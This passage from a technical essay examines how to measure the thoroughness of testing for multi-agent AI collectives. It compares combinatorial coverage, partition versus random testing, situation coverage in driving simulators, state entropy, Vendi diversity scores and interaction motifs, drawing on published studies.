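The pattern is encouraging, but the data include only failures that somebody noticed and traced to a cause. A fault that needs eight factors to coincide would appear rarely and be hard to diagnose, so it could easily be missing from the data. The evidence is also limited to conventional software. In a collective, the number of factors behind a failure depends on how the tester describes the scenario.

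Suppose twenty agents share a reserve that runs dry whenever at least ten of them withdraw heavily at the same time. If each agent's behaviour is a separate factor with the values "heavy" and "light", only ten-way coverage guarantees a run with ten heavy users, and there are 189,190,144 ten-way combinations to cover. If the tester instead uses the number of heavy users as a single factor, covering its 21 values is enough to trigger the failure.

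Some emergent failures are therefore easy to find with a small suite if the tester picks the right factors. In the meeting experiment by Chugh and colleagues, the professor's agent failed when it kept its conversations separate and dealt with three or more assistants. Any pairwise suite that included "number of agents" and "how they share memory" as factors would test this combination. A tester who had listed only tasks, tools and models could reach 100% coverage without running that combination.

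*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the share of untested combinations to estimate the risk that remains. This share measures how much of the listed input space is untested, but it is not a probability of failure, because one untested combination may occur every day and another never.

### What a population adds

With the model as one factor with four values, the example above assumes that all the agents run on the same model. In an open population they may not. If each of 100 agents runs on one of five models, and only the number of agents on each model matters, the number of possible mixes is

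(104 × 103 × 102 × 101) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 4,598,126.

This one factor has 70 times as many values as the earlier example has cells. It also does not specify which agents talk to which. One hundred agents have 9,900 possible one-way links, each of which may or may not exist, so they can form 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ networks, a number with 2,981 digits. Even ten agents can form more than 10²⁷ networks.

The tester has to group the mixes, for example by building each population from blocks of ten identical agents, which reduces the number of mixes to 1,001. But none of these mixes has a single agent of one model among 99 of another, which is the case to test if the worry is that one unusual agent can disrupt the rest.

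Mixes can also be grouped only by which of the five models are present. This gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 cells of very unequal size. Five of the cells contain one mix each, in which all 100 agents run on the same model. The cell with all five models present contains 3,764,376 mixes, or 82% of the total. This grouping therefore doesn't distinguish a population with 20 agents on each model from one with 96 agents on one model and a single agent on each of the others.

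Counting pairs of models instead of whole mixes shortens the list but makes it trivial to complete. Five models form ten pairs, and a single run with all five includes every pair. Pair coverage would then reach 100% unless the tester counted only pairs whose agents had influenced each other.

### When cells beat random tests

Random testing is the natural standard of comparison, because it takes no account of cells at all. Suppose there are 100 equally likely scenarios, 8 of them fail every time, and the tester can afford two tests. The chance of catching a failure depends on how the tester chooses them:

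| Choice of the two tests | Chance of catching a failure |
|---|---|
| Both at random from all 100 | 15.4% |
| One from each of two cells with 1 and 99 scenarios, all failures in the large cell | 8.1% |
| One from each of two cells with 50 scenarios, four failures in each | 15.4% |
| One from each of two cells with 50 scenarios, all failures in one cell | 16.0% |
| One from each of two cells with 8 and 92 scenarios, the failures filling the small cell | 100% |

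If 8 of 100 scenarios fail, two random tests both miss the failures with probability 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.6%, so they have a 15.4% chance of finding at least one. Suppose the scenarios are instead divided into cells of 1 and 99, with one test per cell, and the scenario in the first cell works. Then only the second test can find a failure, and its chance is 8 in 99, or about 8.1%.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991) investigated the conditions behind such differences in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997) summarize the results in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*. Partition testing can do better than random testing, equally well, or worse, but it never does worse if all cells have the same size and receive the same number of tests. This is because, for a fixed average failure rate across the cells, the probability that no test finds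 a failure is highest when all cells have the same failure rate, and in that case it equals the probability for random testing.

Later work extended this guarantee to cells of unequal size, provided that each cell receives tests in proportion to its size. With cells of 64 and 36 scenarios and ten tests, the proportional shares are 6.4 and 3.6 tests, so the tester has to round to 6 and 4 or to 7 and 3. Chan and colleagues show that it is better to round up the share of the cell with the higher failure rate. The tester doesn't know these rates but may be able to guess which is higher, for example from past failures or the complexity of the function involved.

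The guarantee shows how misleading a coverage figure can be for the population of 100 agents. Suppose 8% of all mixes fail, and all the failing mixes are in the large cell, where all five models are present. One test in each of the 31 cells gives 100% coverage, but the single test in the large cell has only a 9.8% chance of finding a failure. Testing 31 mixes drawn at random from the full list has a 92% chance of finding one. A suite that puts 25 of its 31 tests in the large cell, in proportion to the cell's size, also has a 92% chance. Its other six tests can reach at most six of the remaining 30 cells, so its coverage is at most 23%.

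The suite with one test per cell has the advantage if the failure occurs only when all 100 agents run on one particular model. It is certain to run this mix, and the random suite will almost certainly miss it. Populations with a single model are a tiny share of the possible mixes but probably a large share of the collectives that people build. A tester who allocates tests by the number of mixes would neglect them.

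Hamlet and Taylor asked how much dividing inputs into cells can improve testing in general. In their simplest model, all cells are equally likely and each gets one test. Partition testing does best when all failures lie in one cell and every input in that cell fails. One test per cell is then certain to find a failure, while the same number of random tests still has about a 63% chance if there are many cells.

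They also simulated cells with varying failure rates, building on an earlier comparison by Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos. In that comparison, each of 25 cells had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. On average, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests with one per cell. Across many variations of the model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Making the cells more homogeneous changed little, but partition testing gained when the cells with high failure rates were ones that random tests seldom reached.

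Hamlet and Taylor conclude that cells help to find failures when they single out places where failures are likely. They recommend concentrating tests on routines that have failed before, were changed late in the project, or make a programmer uneasy. The counterparts in a collective might be a new model, a rewritten rule for handovers, or a mix of agents that has caused trouble before. They find cells of little value for building confidence in a program that passes. One successful test in each of 100 cells supports only the claim that fewer than about 1 in 25 uses will fail.

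*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) defends partition testing and argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency are wrong. The disagreement is more about which failure patterns are typical than about the arithmetic, and no theory can settle which patterns are typical for agent collectives.

Dividing scenarios into cells can also take too much time to be worthwhile. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) assume perfect cells and a systematic method that never tests the same cell twice. They ask how soon the tested cells contain 90% of all inputs. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic method is faster only if each of its tests takes less than 41 milliseconds, including the time for working out the cells. This objection is weaker for agent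 collectives, because a run with many calls to a language model can take minutes, so a little extra time for choosing the scenario hardly matters. Böhme and Paul also assume that the same input always gives the same result, which is not true of these collectives.

### Experiments with simulated vehicles

Most of the direct evidence on situation coverage comes from driving simulators. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) compared situation coverage with random generation. A simulated car had to find a target on a map without hitting anything, leaving the road or crossing into the other lane without cause. The study measured three distances on each map: from the start to the target, from the target to the previous junction, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. It divided each distance into six levels, giving 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells.

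The coverage-driven method generated 20,000 maps at random and ran only those that fell into an empty cell. The comparison method had the same computing time but ran every map it generated. Both ran each map seven times, with a different seeded fault each time, and the researchers repeated the procedure five times.

| | Coverage-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells reached, of 216 | about 170 (80%) | about 78 (36%) |
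| Seeded faults found, of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average number of faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Share of maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

Coverage was more than twice as high, but the number of faults found was the same. In another experiment, Hawkins and Alexander varied the effort so that coverage ranged from 38% to 68%. Differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how many runs found a fault (r² = 0.168).

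The faults were easy for random testing to find. One random map in five revealed every fault, which left little room for a better method to improve on it. The researchers had seeded 20 faults but used only the seven that were easiest to trigger, because the car's software was so immature that about a third of runs had an accident even without a seeded fault. If a seeded fault was active in such a run, the researchers could wrongly credit the method with finding it when something else had caused the accident.

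The coverage-driven method had its largest advantage on two faults that occurred only while the car was overtaking. The share of runs in which its maps revealed them was 16 percentage points higher, compared with 3 to 6 points for the other faults. Hawkins and Alexander attribute this to the longer journeys required by cells with large distances, which gave the car more chances to overtake. The benefit probably came from the distance axis alone, which happened to lead to situations where failures were likely, as Hamlet and Taylor's analysis would predict.

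Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, used CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, to test a car that brakes when its camera detects another vehicle at a T-junction. The coverage-driven method favoured the weather conditions and junction situations it had used least. An earlier study with the same method had found random generation better at revealing three rather crude faults, so Proma and Alexander made each fault milder, expecting it to be harder to find. One fault, for instance, raised the confidence threshold for detecting a vehicle from the normal 0.70 to 0.80, whereas the earlier study had raised it to 0.95.

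Random generation again revealed more failures overall, although the two methods were about equal on one of the three faults. The counts are noisy. With another fault, the coverage-driven method recorded 27 failures, fewer than with no fault at all. The study also counted failures rather than distinct faults, which puts a method that spreads its tests evenly at a disadvantage, because a random generator that happens to repeat one difficult situation ten times can record ten failures from it. Cells should help when failures are confined to particular cells, but a milder fault causes failures less often without necessarily confining them that way.

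These results do not support situation coverage as a sign of thorough testing, though they do not show that random generation is better. Alexander, who helped to propose the measure, is an author of both studies, so bias against it is unlikely to explain the results. Hawkins and Alexander expect situation coverage to do better on mature and complex systems, where the easy faults are gone, but nobody has yet shown this.

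*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) studies something closer to a collective. One to five simulated pedestrians stand beside a straight 99-metre road while a driverless car approaches. Franco-Vivo compared six types of pedestrian. The simplest chooses its actions at random. Others step into the road when the car comes near, and one has used Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards, to learn when to cross. Each type completed five series of 100 tests for each number of pedestrians. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

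The random pedestrians covered far more of the possible actions than any other type. They also had high situation coverage, but they produced the fewest interesting tests:

| Type of pedestrian | Interesting tests with one pedestrian | Interesting tests with five |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Crosses when the car is near | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Q-learning | 16.0% | 40.2% |

This is partly because the simulation ends a test as soon as something interesting happens, so pedestrians that quickly create a dangerous moment have less time to add new situations to the count. With one or a few pedestrians, the more capable types therefore had lower situation coverage, and a tester who chose between suites by that figure would have picked the less useful one. With five pedestrians, the most capable types had higher situation coverage than the simpler ones. The study does not record whether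 the car passed or failed, so it shows which pedestrians create demanding tests but not which ones find faults.

Its figures also suggest that results for one agent cannot simply be scaled up. If five pedestrians acted independently, and each were as likely as a single pedestrian to make a test interesting, 18% of the tests with random pedestrians and 58% of those with Q-learning would be interesting. The actual figures are 23% and 40%. Any grid for a collective should therefore have a separate axis for the number of agents.

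### How the size of the cells changes the figure

The tester decides how finely to divide each axis, and the coverage figure depends heavily on that decision. Hawkins and Alexander call their choice of six levels arbitrary. The coverage-driven method ran about 170 maps, one in each cell it reached, and covered about 80% of the cells. A different number of levels would change that figure even if the car, the maps and the faults stayed the same. With two levels for each distance, there would be only eight cells, each made of 27 of the old ones. The 46 or so empty cells could leave at most one of the eight without a test, so the maps would cover at least seven of the eight cells, or about 88%. With twelve levels, there would be 1,728 cells, and 170 maps could cover at most 10% of them.

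Choosing combinations instead of whole cells has the same effect. A pairwise suite of 30 runs for the collective with eight factors could cover all 448 pairs but would reach less than 0.05% of the 65,536 cells. A coverage percentage therefore means almost nothing without its list of axes and levels, and two percentages are comparable only if they use the same cells. The tester should also fix the cells before seeing the results, since merging the empty ones afterwards can raise almost any figure. Some testers treat it as a signal to stop when coverage levels off, but this happens sooner when the cells are large.

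No cell size is right in general. Large cells are easy to fill, but they mix scenarios that behave differently, so a single success means little. Scenarios in a small cell more plausibly behave alike, but there are soon too many cells to test. Alexander and colleagues want the division to be based on a theory of why the scenarios in a cell should be alike, for example past experience of what has caused trouble in similar systems. They also suggest that a tester might require around ten different runs in each cell.

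In a collective, a tester could check the assumption that scenarios in the same cell are alike by running several of them, each several times. If results vary no more between scenarios than between repetitions of the same scenario, there is no evidence against treating them as alike. If one scenario nearly always succeeds and another nearly always fails, the cell needs splitting. With two scenarios per cell and ten runs of each, a grid of 32 cells takes 640 runs, and one of 65,536 cells takes more than 1.3 million.

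## Does a wide spread of states and behaviours show that testing was thorough?

A grid of scenarios lists the conditions that the tester set up, but not what the agents did in them. A tester can instead record the agents' behaviour and measure how widely it varies. A suite whose runs all go the same way has plainly explored little, but wide variation does not necessarily show that testing was thorough. Several measures nonetheless use variation to quantify how much a suite has explored.

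### The entropy of visited states

A state describes the collective at one moment, for example what each agent is doing and what the shared files contain. Let *p*ₛ be the share of all recorded visits that went to state *s*. The state-visitation entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₛ log₂ *p*ₛ,

summed over the visited states and measured in bits. It is zero if the runs never leave one state, and log₂ *k* if they divide their visits evenly among *k* states. The number 2^*H* is the effective number of states, meaning the number of evenly visited states that would give the same entropy.

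Suppose a test suite makes 1,000 visits, spread evenly over four states. The table shows the effect of moving one of those visits to a disastrous fifth state, and the effect of adding 1,000 visits to the first state.

| Visits | States reached | Entropy | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to each of four states | 4 | 2.00 bits | 4.00 |
| 250, 250, 250 and 249, plus 1 to the fifth state | 5 | 2.01 bits | 4.03 |
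| 1,250, 250, 250 and 250 | 4 | 1.55 bits | 2.93 |

In the second row the tester has found the disaster, but entropy has risen by less than half a percent. A measure of the share of the five states reached would have risen from 80% to 100%. In the third row the suite still contains every original test, but entropy has fallen by more than a fifth. Entropy therefore lacks the property that adding tests never lowers the score.

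The measure comes from research on exploration. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) asked what an agent could usefully learn in an environment that offers no rewards. One answer is to learn to spread its visits as evenly as possible over the states. In each round, their algorithm estimates how often the current behaviour visits each state and gives rarely visited states a higher reward. It then finds a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns a lot of this reward, and mixes that policy into the behaviour with a small weight.

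For entropy, the reward for a state is −log₂ *p*ₛ, apart from a constant. A state with a quarter of the visits has a reward of 2 and a state with a thousandth of them has a reward of about 10, so the search strongly favours the rare state. But the entropy score multiplies that 10 by the state's share of visits, 0.001, so the state adds only about 0.01 bits. Entropy can therefore be useful for directing a search towards unexplored states even though it is a poor measure of whether the runs have reached them.

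Hazan and colleagues also mention a cross-entropy objective that may encourage even visits more strongly. In its simplest form, it is the average of −log₂ *p*ₛ over a fixed list of states, and lower values are better. With the five states above, it is infinite until a run reaches the fifth state and 3.59 bits after a single visit, so it does show whether any run has reached the disaster. But it needs a list that includes the states no run has reached, and a tester who has such a list can simply report what share of it the runs covered. It can also get worse as tests are added. Another 1,000 visits to the first state would raise it to 4.13 bits.

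### How many states a collective has

The list is hard to obtain because the states of a collective multiply. If each of 50 agents can be in ten local states, such as idle, reading or waiting for a reply, there are 10⁵⁰ joint states. If it does not matter which agent is in which local state, the tester can record only how many agents are in each. This leaves

59! / (50! × 9!) = 12,565,671,261

states, or about 12.6 billion. At one new state per second, visiting them all would take almost 400 years. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues offers no way round this, because the number of rounds that guarantees nearly maximal entropy grows at least in proportion to the number of states.

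Merging the ten local states into three, say working, waiting and finished, leaves 1,326 joint states, which a test suite might plausibly reach. But the joint state with 48 agents working and two waiting covers two very different situations. The two agents may be waiting for results from the others, which is harmless, or for each other, in which case neither will ever continue.

Any workable measure of states therefore relies on an abstraction, a description that leaves out most of the detail. Borgarelli, Enea and colleagues (2024) use one in *Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems* to test distributed protocols, which let several computers agree on shared data even when some crash. They describe a state by a partial observation, such as the contents of logs, the messages or the stage each process has reached. Their test program decides when messages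 arrive and which machines crash, and learns which of these actions lead to new states.

The program earns a bonus of 1 the first time it reaches a state, 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third time and so on. It scores a path by the largest bonus on it, whereas the usual method adds the bonuses up. Suppose one path has four steps with a bonus of 1/2 each, and another has three steps with a bonus of 1/10 each followed by a new state. Ignoring the discount for later steps, the first path has the higher sum (2.0 against 1.3), but the second has the higher maximum (1 against 0.5). Scoring by the maximum therefore leads the program through familiar states to reach the new one.

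Borgarelli and colleagues did not rely on novelty alone, since a state can be new without being interesting. They let the developer add waypoints, which are conditions such as "a leader has been elected", and reward the program for reaching them in order. In tests of three protocol implementations, they steered the search towards 20 of 26 waypoints and found 13 bugs, five of them new. Because the list of waypoints is finite, it could serve as a denominator. The share reached would then measure how much of the developer's idea of the protocol the tests had exercised, much like coverage of a workflow's declared items.

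In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, testers can also group states by the agents' estimates of future reward. A trained agent often has a Q-value for each action, its estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action now. In *FairTest*, Wang and Xie (2026) sort each Q-value into buckets of a fixed width and treat states whose Q-values fall into the same buckets as one abstract state. The team's abstract state is the combination of its members' abstract states.

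With buckets one unit wide, an agent that values its two actions at 3.2 and 3.9 is in the same abstract state as one that values them at 3.9 and 3.2, although the two would choose different actions. Buckets half as wide would separate them. But halving the width can double the number of buckets for each action, so with three agents that each have five actions, the number of joint abstract states can grow by a factor of up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Wang and Xie use these states to predict which runs will go badly. They list only the joint abstract states that occurred in their training data, so the list does not change when a run enters a new one.

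Other tools work without a list. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe MDPFuzz, which models the sequences of states that earlier tests produced and steers new tests towards unseen ones. *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic* reports a test generator that found over a hundred times more distinct chess positions than its baseline. But chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so the share explored was close to zero for both generators.

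A computer game can be small enough for coverage to be measured against a known total. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of agents to test a maze game with doors and buttons. Here the agents are the testers and the game is the system under test. An active agent moves around and presses buttons, while a passive one watches from elsewhere and shares what it sees, since a button may open a door in another room. The active agent earns more reward the less its current observation resembles anything in its memory.

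Ferdous and colleagues measured three kinds of coverage in a game. One level has three doors and four buttons, each with two possible conditions, so entity coverage is out of 14. Connection coverage is out of the level's five connections between a button and a door. Spatial coverage is a heat map of where the agent went, with no percentage. The team of agents achieved higher coverage than a single agent in less time.

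The seven doors and buttons have 2⁷ = 128 joint states. If the wiring allowed it, two of these states would be enough for full entity coverage, one with every door open and every button pressed, and one with every door closed and no button pressed. Connection coverage comes closer to what matters in a collective, because it measures whether one thing affected another. It can be calculated as a fraction of all connections only because the level's designer decided which button opens which door.

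### Comparing whole runs

State-visitation entropy also ignores order. A collective that plans, checks and then publishes a report has the same entropy as one that plans, publishes and then checks, because both visit the same three states equally often. To distinguish them, a tester has to compare their trajectories, the full sequences of states and actions in each run, using a distance that measures how different two runs are.

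The choice of distance between runs can affect whether a failure stands out. Suppose a professor and an assistant try to arrange a meeting. In run A both calendars end up with 3 pm, in run B both have 4 pm, and in run C the professor has 3 pm and the assistant 4 pm. If the distance is the number of calendars that differ, A and B are two apart, but C is one away from each. The failed run lies between the successful ones, and a tester who kept the two most different runs for inspection would discard it. A distance based on whether the calendars agree would separate run C from the others, but a tester who knew to build it would already have the oracle for this failure.

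Once there is a distance or a similarity, the Vendi score of Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng turns it into an effective number of distinct runs. For *n* runs, the tester draws up an *n* × *n* table of similarities from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) and divides every entry by *n*. For a suitable similarity, the eigenvalues λ of this table, which reflect how the runs group together, are never negative and add up to 1. They can therefore replace the visit shares in the entropy formula:

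Vendi score = 2^(−Σ λ log₂ λ).

Two identical runs score 1, two runs with nothing in common score 2, and two runs with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75.

The score has the same weaknesses as entropy. If a tester has two completely different runs and adds 98 copies of the first, the score falls from 2 to 1.06. If the agents did something disastrous in the second run, the suite of 100 runs still scores almost the same as a suite in which nothing unusual happened.

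*Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies diversity directly to collectives with a tool called MASTest. The tool stores test cases and produces new ones by changing the agents' actions at critical states. It measures the diversity of individual agents' behaviour and of the team's behaviour separately. This makes sense because the agents' combined behaviour can be new even when each agent behaves in a familiar way. When choosing which cases to develop further, MASTest balances diversity against failures already found and how often states have occurred. It can assess a test's diversity only after running the test.

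Ma and colleagues tried MASTest in Coop Navi, a simple team navigation task, and in the strategy game StarCraft II. The ranges below cover the different baselines.

| Increase over the baselines | Coop Navi | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between failure scenarios | 30% to 104% | 74% to 370% |
| Number of failure patterns | 71% to 300% | 50% to 500% |

A search that rewards differences should produce scenarios that are further apart, so the increase in distance is weak evidence that testing improved. The increase in failure patterns is more useful because a developer can work on each pattern separately. But someone has to decide when two failures belong to the same pattern, and a 500% increase could mean going from 1 pattern to 6 or from 10 to 60.

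### Failures spread over a grid

FairTest, the tool that Wang and Xie published in September 2026, combines spread with a denominator. It searches for runs in which a team of agents shares its rewards unfairly. Wang and Xie measure fairness with Jain's index, which for rewards *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is

(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)² / (*n* × (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²)).

The index is 1 if all *n* agents receive the same amount and 1/*n* if one agent receives everything. If two of three agents receive one unit each and the third receives nothing, it is 4/6, or 0.67. A run fails if its index is at or below 0.67 in a game about gathering food, or at or below 0.80 in the other two tasks.

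Wang and Xie measure how varied the failures are by dividing the joint state space into a grid. Failure coverage is the share of cells that at least one failing run passed through. Adding tests can't lower it, but it doesn't measure how much was tested, because only failing runs count. A perfectly fair team has no failing runs, so it would score 0% however long the testers worked. An unfair run also marks every cell it visited, including those it passed through before anything went wrong.

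Wang and Xie compared FairTest with four other methods on three tasks, using agents trained with either IQL or QMIX. In IQL, each agent learns on its own. QMIX trains the agents together and combines their value estimates. GMT, which uses a generative model to propose unfamiliar starting states, was the strongest competitor in four of the six settings.

| Task and training | GMT: failures | GMT: failure coverage | FairTest: failures | FairTest: failure coverage |
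|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks, IQL | 546 | 38.6% | 1,127 | 39.1% |
| Covering landmarks, QMIX | 736 | 53.1% | 1,055 | 44.1% |
| Gathering food, IQL | 6,576 | 99.1% | 20,592 | 98.5% |
| Gathering food, QMIX | 6,369 | 98.6% | 19,403 | 96.7% |
| Chasing prey, IQL | 499 | 41.6% | 4,523 | 88.9% |
| Chasing prey, QMIX | 273 | 33.8% | 1,931 | 82.1% |

In three settings, GMT covered more of the grid than FairTest but found far fewer failures. Wang and Xie explain that GMT avoids states it has already visited, so its failures are scattered, while FairTest concentrates on the most unfair runs. In the food game, both tools covered nearly the whole grid, so their coverage scores were almost the same, even though one reported three times as many failures.

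The failure counts need some caution because FairTest's count of 20,592 exceeds the budget of 18,000 episodes that Wang and Xie state for every method. The tool must have run more episodes than that or counted some of them more than once. If it did run more episodes, it is even more striking that it covered less of the grid than GMT in three settings.

Coverage does add information that a count of failures lacks. In the food game with IQL, random testing and MASTest found similar numbers of failures on average (4,702 and 4,323), but the failures from random testing covered 88.8% of the grid, while those from MASTest covered 6.4%. A developer would learn much more from the random-testing failures.

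MASTest had the lowest failure coverage of all five methods in every setting, even though its designers built it to find diverse failures. Part of the reason may be that they designed it to find functional failures, not unfairness. Its results also varied enormously between repetitions. Still, the failures it found appeared widely spread in the study by Ma and colleagues and very narrowly spread on this grid. Anyone who claims that a suite is diverse therefore has to specify what differs between the runs and how they measured it.

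### When the collective itself is uniform

A low diversity score can mean that the tests were too similar or that the collective behaves in much the same way whatever the test. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, note that common training methods favour agents with similar strategies, mainly to save computation. Even a thorough test suite would record little variety in such a team.

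*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a collective's structure affects its Vendi score. In each setting, groups of language-model agents held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 research topics and wrote one proposal per discussion, for a total of 1,000. Groups of agents playing junior researchers, with no senior member, scored 8.08. Groups playing experts from different fields scored only 4.65, though one might expect them to be more varied.

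These scores measure the variety of ideas, not of test runs, but the same problem arises with test runs. Both settings had the same topics and the same number of discussions. A tester who saw only the 4.65 could not tell whether to write more varied tests or to accept that this collective produces similar results. The tester could find out by running the same suite on a second collective with a different structure. If that one scores much higher, the suite was able to elicit variety and the first collective is probably uniform.

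Diversity increased only slightly when Chen and colleagues raised the group size from three agents to seven. The Vendi score rose from about 3.1 to 3.3, so the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. A tester who expected diversity to grow with the number of agents would wrongly conclude that the test suite for the larger group was less thorough.

It also matters whether the tester measures diversity within runs or across them. Within a single discussion, the ideas moved further apart from round to round, but the proposals from separate discussions still resembled one another. The comparison across runs is the relevant one for judging how much another run would add.

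Changing the collective can raise the score directly. When the agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, the discussions started with more variety. A tester could also raise the temperature of the models. Both changes produce a different system, so the added variety doesn't measure how well the tests explored the original one.

Low diversity is not always a defect, either. Chen and colleagues note that it is appropriate for tasks in physics or policy where facts constrain the answer. If a collective's job is to calculate an invoice, a hundred different requests for the same invoice should produce the same amount. An adequacy criterion that required diverse outcomes would penalise the collective for being reliable.

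The Vendi score appears to capture what people mean by variety. When five experts judged which set of proposals in each pair was more varied, they agreed with the score in 87% of cases. They agreed with two other measures, based on average distances, in 81% and 82% of cases. But neither the experts' judgements nor the score could show how many kinds of proposal were missing from both sets.

The main obstacle to treating a wide spread as evidence of thorough testing is that the tester may not know how many behaviours are possible. An effective number of 8 is a good result if the collective is capable of ten kinds of behaviour and a poor one if it is capable of a thousand. A tester can divide entropy by its maximum, log₂ *k*, to get a figure between 0 and 100%, but only if the number of possible states *k* is known. A suitable abstraction may make *k* known, and the share of states reached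 is then easier to interpret than entropy and more sensitive to rare states. If *k* is unknown, a diversity score that levels off shows only that the current way of generating tests has stopped producing new behaviour.

### Spread as a guide for the search

Researchers who use diversity can reply that they rarely claim it proves testing was sufficient. They use it to guide the search for new tests, which only requires knowing which of two candidates differs more from the tests already in the suite.

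Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, tested this use on three single agents: a parking agent, a self-driving car and a walking humanoid. An existing tool, INDAGO, searched for scenarios in which a statistical model predicted the agent would fail. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, also favoured scenarios unlike those already selected. To count distinct failures, they grouped the failing runs by the path the agent had taken.

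Over 50 repetitions, the median number of distinct failures rose from 5 to 7 for parking and from 3 to 5.5 for the car, but stayed at 1 for the humanoid. The parking agent's total number of failures fell from 14.5 to 10, so the search found fewer repeats of known failures and more new ones. The search also found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner in all three cases.

The car tests also show that varied scenarios need not produce varied behaviour. The original tool's failing scenarios were slightly more evenly spread than the new tool's (an entropy of 62 against 57, on a scale up to 100), though the difference was not statistically significant. Its failing behaviour was much less evenly spread, at 34 against 72. A tester who looked only at the inputs would have seen no advantage in the new tool.

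Results here also depended on how the distance between scenarios was measured. Bartlett and colleagues compared an ordinary geometric distance with one based on clusters of similar scenarios. In one configuration for the car, the geometric distance led to 50 failures and the cluster-based distance to 36, but each led to six distinct failures, and the first failure took more than twice as long to find with the geometric distance. For the humanoid, one combination of the cluster-based distance with a rule for selecting scenarios produced no results.

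Diversity has successfully guided other searches. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* presents a method that systematically generates varied adversarial scenarios for multi-agent systems. *Diversity-oriented testing for competitive game agent via constraint-guided adversarial agent training* adds constraints to an opponent's training so that it learns different ways of beating the agent under test. On four StarCraft II maps, this exposed more varied failures than the baselines did. In a doctoral thesis on ordinary programs, Elgendy found that using differences in bytecode, the compiled form of a program, improved fault detection by up to 7.8%. How well diversity correlates with faults in neural networks is a separate and disputed question.

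The right emphasis on diversity depends on where the failures lie. FairTest keeps only a fraction of its candidate runs for further search. When Wang and Xie concentrated the search by reducing that fraction from 20% to 5%, the number of failures found in the landmark task with IQL rose by 43%. In the food game, the same change lowered the number by about 6%. A tester does not know in advance which approach suits the system under test, so dividing the budget between broad and concentrated search is sensible.

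A search can also follow signals unrelated to spread. DisQ, a method by Gross and colleagues, looks for disagreement between agents. Agents that share a reward should have similar expectations of how well a run will go, so a large gap between their highest Q-values suggests that they may fail to coordinate. DisQ calculates this gap for a starting state without running the test, whereas MASTest has to execute a run to judge its diversity. This matters when each run takes a lot of time or computation, but DisQ needs access to the agents' Q-values, which agents driven by a language model don't usually have.

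Gross and colleagues set the threshold so that about 10% of starting states showed a gap. In a task where two agents must spread out over landmarks, those states accounted for 16% of the failures when the agents shared one network and 22% when each had its own. In a game with knights, wizards and zombies, the figures were 11% and 6%, no better than choosing starting states at random. Between 63% and 85% of the failing runs in that game showed no large disagreement at any step, so even a search that tracked disagreement throughout each run would have had no signal for most of the failures.

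## Do patterns of interaction give something to count?

Entropy and diversity scores can't show what fraction of possible behavior was tested, because nobody can list everything a collective might do. The ways a few agents can contact one another are easier to list. A tester can turn the record of each run into an interaction graph, whose nodes are the agents and whose edges show who contacted or influenced whom. Any three agents in that graph form one of a limited number of patterns, and that number can be the denominator for measuring coverage.

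### Motifs and a candidate measure

The idea comes from general research on networks. In *Network motifs* (2002), Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues defined motifs as patterns of connections that occur significantly more often in a network than in randomized networks. They found motifs in networks from biochemistry, neurobiology, ecology and engineering. A pattern can be a motif in one network but not in another, as IEEE's *Network motifs* explains.

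For coverage, a motif has to mean any connected pattern among a few agents, whether or not it is unusually frequent. A rare pattern may be the one that causes trouble, and a list of unusually frequent patterns would depend on the runs being assessed.

Each pair of agents has four possibilities: no contact, contact in one direction, contact in the other, or both. Three agents form three pairs, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements. Ten of them leave at least one agent without contact, and the other 54 connect all three. Many of the 54 differ only in which agent occupies which place. For example, a chain from one agent through another to a third has six versions. Ignoring these differences leaves 13 connected patterns.

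A temporal motif also records the order of the contacts. Suppose agent A writes to B, and B writes to C. Information from A's message can reach C only if A wrote first, but the pattern without times is the same in either order.

A candidate coverage measure would label each agent by its role, say planner, worker or checker, and report the share of possible labelled motifs that at least one run has produced. With three roles and any number of agents in each, the denominator is 273:

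| Roles of the three agents | Choices of roles | Motifs for each choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 1 | 54 | 54 |
| Two alike | 6 | 30 | 180 |
| All alike | 3 | 13 | 39 |
| Total | | | 273 |

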